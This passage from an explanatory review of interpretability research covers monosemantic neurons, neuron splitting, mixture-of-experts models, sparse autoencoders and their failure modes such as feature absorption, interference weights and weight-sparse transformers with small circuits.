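With 1,024 neurons, or two per feature, the number of monosemantic neurons depended on the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the weights at each step. Networks with different learning rates reached the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic neurons while others had about one monosemantic neuron per feature. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. Extra neurons therefore made a readable solution possible without increasing the loss, but training didn't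 always find it.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which filter out weak interference as in the pentagon. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1 and let them shrink slowly towards zero. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. A penalty on total activation, the more usual way to make activity sparse, could produce about as many monosemantic neurons, but too strong a penalty hurt performance.

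Whether the more readable networks had higher losses depended on their number of neurons. Between 256 and 512 neurons, networks with negative starting biases had slightly higher losses than those without. Above 512 neurons, where neurons outnumbered features, they had slightly lower losses. Adding neurons beyond that point barely reduced the loss but kept increasing the number of monosemantic neurons. Their share of all neurons peaked at about one neuron per feature, possibly because the largest networks needed longer training.

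The main drawback of width was therefore the extra computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that fully connected networks did better for the same amount of computation.

Even the most readable networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, which together compute a simple linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. There were 33 of these neurons when the packed input had 32 numbers, 65 when it had 64 and 130 when it had 128. Because their number depends on the size of the input, adding more neurons to the network doesn't get rid of them. Real transformer layers may need similar neurons, since the residual stream they read from is probably packed too. Networks were also less readable when many features were present at once. When the average input contained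 128 features, twice as many as the 64 numbers that carried them, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

The features with two neurons are consistent with the premise that readable networks have no spare copies, because Jermyn and colleagues found that the two neurons do different jobs. Together they distinguish a feature that is probably present from one that is probably interference, and then recover the feature's strength. Losing either neuron would presumably make the output worse, so a network can have more neurons than features and still have no redundancy.

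### Splitting a fixed number of weights over more neurons

One way to widen a network without adding weights is to spread the existing weights over more neurons. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, start with a small trained network and split each neuron into two or four. Each new neuron gets a separate portion of the original's input connections and a copy of its output connections. The copies add weights, so the researchers delete the smallest weights until the total is what it was before. They then continue training and compare the result with an unsplit network that had the same amount of training.

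Their simplest task has 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four. The network must answer "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are true. They treat each group as a feature, so they know exactly what the network should represent. A network with eight neurons got 78.7% of test cases right. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the researchers kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

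A random split makes it less likely that two features collide fully in a neuron, because all eight of their inputs have to reach it. Kong and colleagues calculate that doubling the number of neurons in this way cuts the expected number of such collisions by a factor of about 128. But a random split also breaks up features. If each half gets 16 of the 32 inputs, the four inputs of a particular group stay together in only about one split in ten. With eight neurons to split, a little over half of the groups would then remain intact in at least one neuron, which may explain much of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

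The method also improved image classifiers and in some settings doubled their accuracy. Most of these classifiers were small networks that worked on the outputs of a separate, pretrained image model. The gains were largest when the classifier had few neurons, as expected if crowding is the problem. Grouping related inputs worked only about as well as random splitting, probably because the grouping method didn't find the true features.

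Removing connections may have worked here but not for Jermyn and colleagues because each feature in the true-or-false task depends on only four inputs, so a neuron can lose the other 28 without losing information about it. Jermyn and colleagues had mixed every feature into all 64 inputs, so any missing connection removed some information about every feature. This can't fully explain the difference, because removing connections also worked for the image classifiers, whose inputs probably mix many features. Kong and colleagues also cut connections after an initial period of training, and they compared networks with equal numbers of weights instead of equal computation.

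Kong and colleagues used two indirect measures of interference, the share of a dimension that each feature gets and the similarity between different neurons' weights. Both improved along with accuracy, but the researchers didn't test whether people or language models could describe the neurons. Similarity is a weak measure here because the method creates many pairs of neurons with no inputs in common, and these have a similarity of zero regardless of what they represent. The better evidence comes from the true-or-false task, where the researchers could recover the correct groups from the weights more accurately after splitting. This shows that splitting made the weights easier to read in a task where the features were known in advance. Nobody has shown the same for the image classifiers.

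### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models are already large and activate sparsely to save compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feedforward layer consists of many separate networks, called experts. A component called the router selects a few experts for each token, and only those run.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, adapted the toy model of superposition to this design. They trained networks on 100 features with 20 dimensions in total, either in one piece or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Their measure is the number of features per dimension. For an ordinary network, this is

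Σ ‖Wᵢ‖² / m,

where a fully represented feature adds about 1 to the sum and an ignored feature adds about 0. For a network with experts, they average this over the experts, weighted by how much the router uses each one. A value above 1 means superposition. The ordinary network had the highest value, and the value fell towards 1 as the number of experts rose.

Part of this improvement came from representing fewer features. The ordinary network represented more features than it had dimensions, while the networks with experts tended to represent about one per dimension. Their reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition", so their result doesn't show that individual neurons have one meaning.

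In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested neurons in 12 real language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, the concept probably has a neuron of its own. Single neurons in mixture-of-experts models often did nearly as well as larger groups, while those in ordinary models did much worse. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts had better results. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

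Total size doesn't seem to explain this. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about seven billion parameters but uses one billion at a time, did better than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses all seven billion.

But the method favours models with experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any layer and, in models with experts, from any expert, which gives those models many more chances to have a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. This is reasonable, since an expert does nothing on other tokens, but it means that the router had already partly sorted the tokens. A neuron that detects one concept well may also respond to others that were rare or absent in the test.

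They also suggest that whole experts are easy to interpret. A language model described each expert based on the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest, and a second test measured how well the description distinguished passages on which the expert was active from others. Most experts scored above 0.8 out of 1. One of these closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion. It used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert, and sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if the features were random. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, so experts are more coherent than chance but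 seem to cover many unrelated things.

Lasy and colleagues think that experts mix unrelated features for the same reason neurons do, which is that those features rarely occur together. Separating features into experts may therefore reduce the mixing within neurons but recreate it within experts.

Both studies examined OLMoE-1B-7B, but their findings conflict less than they seem to. An expert might make its largest contributions in one narrow situation and still be active in many others. Descriptions based on its largest outputs would miss those other situations, just as ratings based on a neuron's strongest activations can miss its other meanings.

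### Whether larger models are easier to read

If extra neurons relieve crowding, larger models might have more readable neurons. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested this on nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, using the two-image choice task described earlier, and kept the 76,000 that passed quality checks.

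Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not do noticeably better with larger models or with models trained on larger datasets, and they did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. Scores fell sharply when the researchers used new images that activated the unit a little less strongly, so 80% overstates how well participants understood the units. Within models, units that were active less often were not meaningfully easier to interpret, which is evidence against the idea that sparse activity alone makes a neuron interpretable.

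A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with software that judges how similar images are. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with the human scores, about as high as the noise in the human scores allowed. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

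Colin and colleagues have since shown that the original task is unreliable for comparing models. They repeated it for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating example images with ones that gave almost no information about the unit. People should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 scored slightly higher in the original study, but ViT-B/32 scores higher after subtracting these baselines. The automated scores imitate the same task and may have the same problem. The earlier rankings are therefore weak evidence for or against larger models being easier to interpret.

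Their own study, which had people locate and describe features, includes two image models that differ mainly in size. The larger one scored 86 for locating features and the smaller one 80. People also agreed slightly more about what the larger model's features were, but their descriptions fit the images no better. Four newer models of the larger size, trained with different methods, scored between 71 and 80 for locating features, so the training method mattered at least as much as size. These tests used features from sparse autoencoders, so they don't show whether a larger model's individual neurons are easier to interpret.

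Extra width also has different effects in the toy experiments and in real models. Jermyn and colleagues always used 512 features, so every extra neuron reduced the crowding. A larger real model can use its extra neurons to represent more features, even when the training data stay the same. In Elhage and colleagues' language models, for example, a neuron that responded to hexadecimal numbers in a small model seemed to split into several neurons in a larger one, each for a particular hexadecimal character. Finer features like these may be why WideResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers, had no clear advantage in the human study.

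Kong and colleagues tested the difference by changing the number of image categories a classifier had to learn. When the number of categories stayed the same, splitting neurons helped less as the classifier got wider, which suggests that crowding was decreasing. When they increased the number of categories along with the width, splitting kept much more of its benefit. Categories are only a rough stand-in for features, but the result fits the idea that crowding depends on the number of neurons per feature. Language contains very many rare facts and expressions, so a language model could probably use many more neurons for new features before it had spare ones.

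## Sparse codes learned after training

Neurons can be hard to interpret even when activations are sparse enough to rule out superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) trained language models to use only one neuron at a time. Features in such a model can't have overlapping patterns, because no two neurons are ever active together, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

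They explain this with one on/off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training a model to predict the next word therefore favors a neuron that fires for two features.

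Squared error doesn't necessarily create this incentive, so Bricken and colleagues left the language model unchanged and used squared error to train a second network to represent the language model's activations as a sparse code.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder starts from *x*, the list of activations in one layer, and computes

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x′ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder, which turns *x* into a longer list of numbers, *z*. Each row of E tests for one direction, the bias *b* sets how strong the match must be, and the ReLU sets anything below that threshold to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its number in *z* and adds the results. *c* is a fixed offset. The set of directions is the dictionary, and an entry is one direction together with its number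 in *z*.

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty, the sum of the entries of *z* multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can produce the same *x* from infinitely many codes *z*, and the penalty favours codes with a small sum, which usually have few nonzero entries. A larger λ gives a sparser code that reproduces *x* less accurately.

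Many newer autoencoders use top-k selection instead. They keep the *k* largest numbers in *z* and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active entries directly and doesn't need the penalty.

The earlier table lists the readouts for the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. An autoencoder with five entries would give exactly the same readouts if its encoder and decoder both used the pentagon's five directions and its biases were all −0.309. Elhage and colleagues knew those directions, but an autoencoder has to find them from the activations alone.

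Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder over more powerful algorithms because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model can't access. The encoder has much the same form as a layer of the model, so it should have similar abilities. They applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion sets of activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 entries, or eight per neuron.

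The result is a large, sparse code that is separate from the network. The language model's weights and loss don't change, and its neurons are as mixed as before. Only people who want to study the model have to deal with the code's extra size. The code also doesn't make the model more fragile, because the model doesn't use it to produce its output. If Elhage and colleagues are right that a trained network approximates a larger, sparser one, the autoencoder is an attempt to reconstruct that larger network's activity. The drawback is that researchers are reading an approximation and have to check that it matches what the model does.

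### Ratings of entries and neurons

To find out whether entries were easier to interpret than neurons, one of the researchers rated both without knowing which was which. The team's earlier ratings had focused too much on the strongest activations, so this time they divided each unit's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 entries and neurons, considering how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the unit's effect on the model's output.

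The median score was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant roughly "quite interpretable", and 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Anthropic's language model Claude also did better on entries. Given a description of a unit, it had to judge whether the unit made a particular next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

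One entry responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active. The share is 98% when the entry is strongly active but only 25% when it is barely active, so even this entry doesn't respond only to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the entry's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

These ratings all came from one author, and the model was tiny. Later work has narrowed the contrast. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders. Transcoders are closely related to sparse autoencoders, but they predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. In the later layers of most models, about half of the transcoder activity came from entries that closely matched a single neuron in both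 their input and output directions. In one layer they studied closely, the typical matching entry fired only about a third as often as its neuron.

So a learned code often seems to keep a neuron's strong activations and drop its weak ones. This fits their finding that the strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder entries, but that neurons were noticeably harder to interpret once the test included weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues deliberately included weak activations, which probably explains part of the large gap they found.

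Learned codes still have an advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder entry activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while the figure for neurons was close to zero.

But many of the extra entries depend on where training started. In a dictionary of about 32,000 entries, 9,800 had a close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. In a dictionary of about a million entries, only 22,000 had a close match. An entry that appears in one training run and not in the next might still describe the model reasonably well, but it is hard to call it one of the model's own features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds that neurons can be as sparse a basis as autoencoder entries and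 recommends comparing every new dictionary method with neurons.

### Whether sparsity itself makes a code readable

An autoencoder might produce readable entries from almost any activity, even activity unrelated to what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the finished models and on versions with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. One version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens, and had random weights everywhere else.

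For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 entries and was then tested on its descriptions by fuzzing. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in the smallest models. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, most of the resulting entries were either tied to a single token or impossible to make sense of.

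Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token received fresh random numbers, so the model's input for the word "cat" was different each time. Description scores fell almost to chance. The autoencoder in this control selected its 32 largest entries like the others, so sparsity alone isn't enough to make a code readable. The model's activity also needs some consistent relationship to the text, although the model doesn't need to have learned anything.

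Most entries in random models fired on only one or a few tokens, while entries in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider variety, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A description such as "fires on the word *file*" can therefore be accurate and get a high score without revealing any learned computation.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar scores. Text may already have a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the directions change but the sparse list *z* stays the same. Alternatively, random layers may strengthen this structure or even create it. When they passed unstructured random numbers through a small random network, an autoencoder could rewrite the output almost as sparsely as when the input was sparse.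 They found some support for both explanations and did not settle which matters more in language models. They also stress that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, even though average description scores don't reflect the difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, each dictionary direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. In tests of descriptions, restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and ordinary ones scored 0.90. The two also performed about equally well at changing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

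An autoencoder can still learn a fair amount within a limit of 37 degrees, so this result is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems. A typical autoencoder with completely fixed random directions explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary one, and was also worse at changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on autoencoders.

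*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats these findings as part of a wider problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. The paper collects similar false positives that probes, autoencoders and circuit-finding methods produced on random neural networks. It recommends comparing each result with the same analysis of a randomised network, but calls passing this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well. Small changes to an input can also alter which entries of a sparse code fire.

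### How a sparsity penalty can mislead

The penalty favors codes with few active entries, but the sparsest code isn't always the easiest to understand. The mildest problem is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one entry in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found one entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary with 512 entries, and three in a dictionary with 4,096. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fired on strings that decoded into ordinary text, a pattern they didn't recognize at first.

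That kind of splitting can teach researchers something about the model, but it is less helpful when the general concept disappears. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate entries for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. The number of entries for a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary, which complicates using autoencoders to measure superposition.

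Feature absorption is more serious, because it leaves an entry that looks right but has hidden gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how it arises when one feature always comes with another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose that 10% of the words in some text start with S and 2% are the word "short". The model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1.

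In the readable code, one entry fires on every word that starts with S and another fires on "short". In the absorbing code, the S entry does not fire on "short", and the "short" entry's direction is the sum of both features' directions, so that entry alone can reconstruct the activity.

| Word | Share of words | Readable code: S entry, "short" entry | Absorbing code: S entry, "short" entry |
|---|---|---|---|
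| Starts with S, but isn't "short" | 8% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | 2% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Any other word | 90% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average of ‖z‖₁ | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both codes rebuild the activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The penalty is 0.08 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.12 for the readable code and 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 for the absorbing code. Training therefore pushes toward the absorbing code, in which the S entry means "starts with S, unless the word is *short*".

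Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption also lowers the penalty. If the "short" entry absorbs a fraction δ of the S direction, the penalty in this example is 0.08 + 0.02 × (2 − δ), which falls steadily as δ rises. Their proof allows the combined direction to be longer than the others. If every direction must have length one, as in the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, the "short" entry has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1. The penalty for full absorption is then about 0.108, still less than the 0.12 without absorption.

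Top-k selection has the same problem, because absorption frees one of the *k* places for another feature. *C²R* (2026) proves that both methods favour splitting and absorption over the readable code when reconstruction is equally good.

Chanin and colleagues found a real case of the "short" example in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One entry seemed to detect words that start with S but did not fire on "short". A separate entry for "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small part of the direction for S. When they removed this part, the entry no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. So the model was using information about the first letter even though the entry that seemed to represent it did not fire.

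They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This matters for safety because an entry used to detect deception could look correct when people inspect its strongest activations and still miss particular kinds of deception that have their own entries.

The penalty can also produce entries that match no single feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial activations from known features and varied how many entries the autoencoder could have active at a time. Their smallest test had five features, with an average of two present at a time. An autoencoder with an average of two active entries learned all five correctly. When they started another autoencoder from the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active entries, training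 moved it away. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and the entries for those four took on part of its direction.

This happens because an autoencoder with too few active entries to represent every feature can reduce its average error by combining features that often occur together in one entry. In one test, the researchers restricted the autoencoder to five active entries, although 11 of the 50 features were present on average. The dictionary it learned had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one. The true features in these tests were all at right angles to each other, so the mixing came from the autoencoder and not from the activations.

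Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with the opposite sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an entry for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", which would make no sense to a reader. Allowing too many active entries also mixed features, but many entries were still correct, whereas allowing too few affected every entry. In the two language models they tested, entries were most useful for detecting concepts when about 200 were active at once. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100, so they would probably be more readable if they were less sparse.

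### What the code leaves out

The rebuilt activations *x′* never exactly match *x*. To measure how much this matters, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations in their one-layer model with the rebuilt ones and tested how well it still predicted text. With 4,096 entries, the loss increased by 21% as much as it would have if they had set all the activations to zero. With 131,072 entries, the figure was 5.5%. They warn that these percentages may be misleading because the remaining loss probably comes from a very large number of rare features, so each further improvement needs many more entries.

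Researchers who need the model to behave exactly as before often add the difference, x − x′, back to the rebuilt activations, but some of the activity the model depends on then has no label.

A small difference between *x* and *x′* doesn't guarantee that the entries are right, either. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 artificial features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, which used top-k selection, found 43%. The autoencoders found mainly the most common features.

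The compressed sensing formula, with its constant again set to one, gives about 100 dimensions for these numbers, so the features were about as crowded as the formula allows. Recovery was still possible, because the top-k autoencoder found 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally common. The other three found almost none in that case, although they explained about two thirds of the variation.

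Part of what a code reconstructs may not affect the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer and trained a simple linear correction for the layer's output. This rebuilt the output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it preserved the model's predictions better. How accurately a code rebuilds activations is therefore a poor guide both to whether its entries are correct and to whether they affect predictions.

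### Comparison with simple probes

If sparse codes separate a model's concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. For each task, they trained a probe on up to 128 autoencoder entries, choosing those whose activity differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared this with probes trained directly on the language model's activations, including logistic regression.

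They asked whether adding the autoencoder probes would help someone who already had the simple methods, rather than just which method won most often. For each task, this person would choose the method that did best on validation data and then use it on new data. With plenty of training examples, the person would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

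On average, sparse codes did not improve probes when data were scarce or unbalanced. The researchers had expected them to help because a probe that can choose among ready-made concepts has less to learn. Autoencoder probes also did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language. Denser codes gave better probes than sparser ones, which fits the finding that many autoencoders have too few active entries.

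Absorption may partly explain these results. Chanin and colleagues found in their tests that no autoencoder entry detected a word's first letter as well as a simple linear probe did. A probe can use the whole direction for "starts with S", including the part that a sparse code has moved into the entry for "short".

The labels were of some use. In one task, a probe used eight entries to detect the phrase "living room", but one of them responded to equipment for scientific experiments. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the entries by the relevance of their labels and kept only the top one, the probe did slightly better on text in other languages. This approach also helped on one of the two other tasks they tried.

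These tasks may understate the usefulness of sparse codes, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. An autoencoder doesn't need labels, so it can find concepts that nobody would have trained a probe for, such as base64 strings that contain ordinary text. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also used autoencoders to look for mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in datasets. The autoencoders found such problems, but so did simple methods that didn't use a sparse code.

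## Networks with few connections

To understand how a network works, a reader needs to know both its features and how they affect one another. In a packed network, features that share dimensions also have to share weights, so two unrelated features can be strongly connected. This can make the connections confusing even when every feature has a clear label.

### Interference weights

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is a small example. Its network computes

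x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

and the table WᵀW has 25 entries, one for the effect of each feature on each readout. The network's task is to copy every feature to its own readout, so the ideal table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The pentagon does have the five ones, but it also has ten entries of 0.309 and ten of −0.809. These twenty are interference weights. They exist only because five directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions.

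None of these connections improves the network. Suppose that inputs contain at most two features, each at strength 1, and that all pairs are equally common. Deleting the −0.809 connection from feature 1 to readout 3 would raise that readout from 0 to 0.691 when both features are present and change nothing on other inputs. Deleting the 0.309 connection from feature 1 to readout 2 would remove the false reading of feature 2 when features 1 and 3 are present, but it would equally often weaken the true reading when features 1 and 2 are present.

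In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a larger network of this kind, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Only 100 of its 10,000 connections between features do the copying. They trained two networks from different random starts and compared their weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar pattern in the one-layer language model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

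A reader can't filter out interference in the language model's base64 feature by ignoring small weights, because the feature's sensible and senseless connections overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap by giving a toy network a task in which each output depends on its own random combination of inputs, which is harder than copying.

A more reliable test is to delete a connection and see whether the loss rises. But a dictionary with ten million features has about 100 trillion pairs of features to test. Olah and colleagues therefore compared some signs of a useful connection that take less compute to check, such as how often the connection has any effect, and found them promising in toy models. They describe all of this as preliminary. They also think that people checking whether a model is aligned can probably ignore interference weights, although they aren't fully convinced.

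### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They used a transcoder to replace its neurons with 4,096 features. They then multiplied out the weight matrices to get the direct effect of every input token, position and feature on every feature and output token, along with the weights that control attention. This gave 331 million connections, over a hundred times as many as the model has parameters.

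One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After reading up to "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. The model still predicts "E" because other parts of the network lower the score of "utions", and "E" is the only continuation they all score fairly highly.

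Turner and colleagues gave each connection two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a connection of weight *w* to output token *j*, this is

½ w² × the average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where *s* is the strength of the source and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to the token. If pⱼ is one half, pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 0.25. If pⱼ is one in ten thousand, it is about 0.0001, so even a connection three times as large would be nearly 300 times less effective. The "utions" connection is large but about a thousand times less effective than the best connections from "IN".

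The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss from removing the connection. A negative score means the connection is harmful. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but it takes far more computation because most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others.

Both helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights sensibly pointed to pieces of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds mostly to the ends of French words, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script. Sorting connections by effectiveness worked better than sorting by size. In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective were all helpful, but helpful and harmful connections were mixed in the middle of the range.

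Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But removing 85% still left about 50 million of the 331 million connections, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Nearly half of a random sample of connections had positive average helpfulness, so even a perfect filter would leave many. Researchers could perhaps keep only 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, if they accepted losing a tenth of the total helpfulness.

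Removing interference weights made parts of the model easier to read but didn't produce a small diagram of the whole model. Turner and colleagues suspect the problem is the choice of features. For example, a model might use parts of speech to decide which words can follow which. Describing one such rule in terms of single tokens would take thousands of connections. Their transcoder also had some polysemantic features, so a better transcoder might help.

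### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues instead trained models to have few connections. Their models were small transformers that predicted Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at the start and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was nonzero in most places in the network.

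With so few connections, spreading a concept out uses up many of them. A neuron needs one connection to read a concept that occupies one channel of the residual stream (one of its axes), but ten to read a concept spread over ten channels. The limit on connections also gives the channels a meaning they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the axes would make most of the zero weights nonzero and break the limit.

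One post from the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes the main advantage of these networks as certainty that interactions are sparse and include no interference weights. This applies if the neurons and channels are themselves the features. If a neuron still represented two concepts, interference would return.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the right continuation depends on whether a variable was earlier defined as a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

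The search gives each node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation.

The circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. They were also necessary for the tasks, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed only the circuit.

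Making a model of a given size sparser produced smaller circuits but a worse model. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant eased this trade-off, giving both better predictions of code and smaller circuits. This is more direct evidence for the link between size and readability than the comparisons of ordinary large and small models. Longer training also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

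Limiting activity improved the trade-off up to a point, then made it worse. Activations in the residual stream also became sparser as the researchers removed weights, without direct pressure on the activations. So sparse weights and sparse activations can reinforce each other.

### Two circuits

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It relies on an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then averages the earlier tokens' "values", giving more weight to those whose keys match the query.

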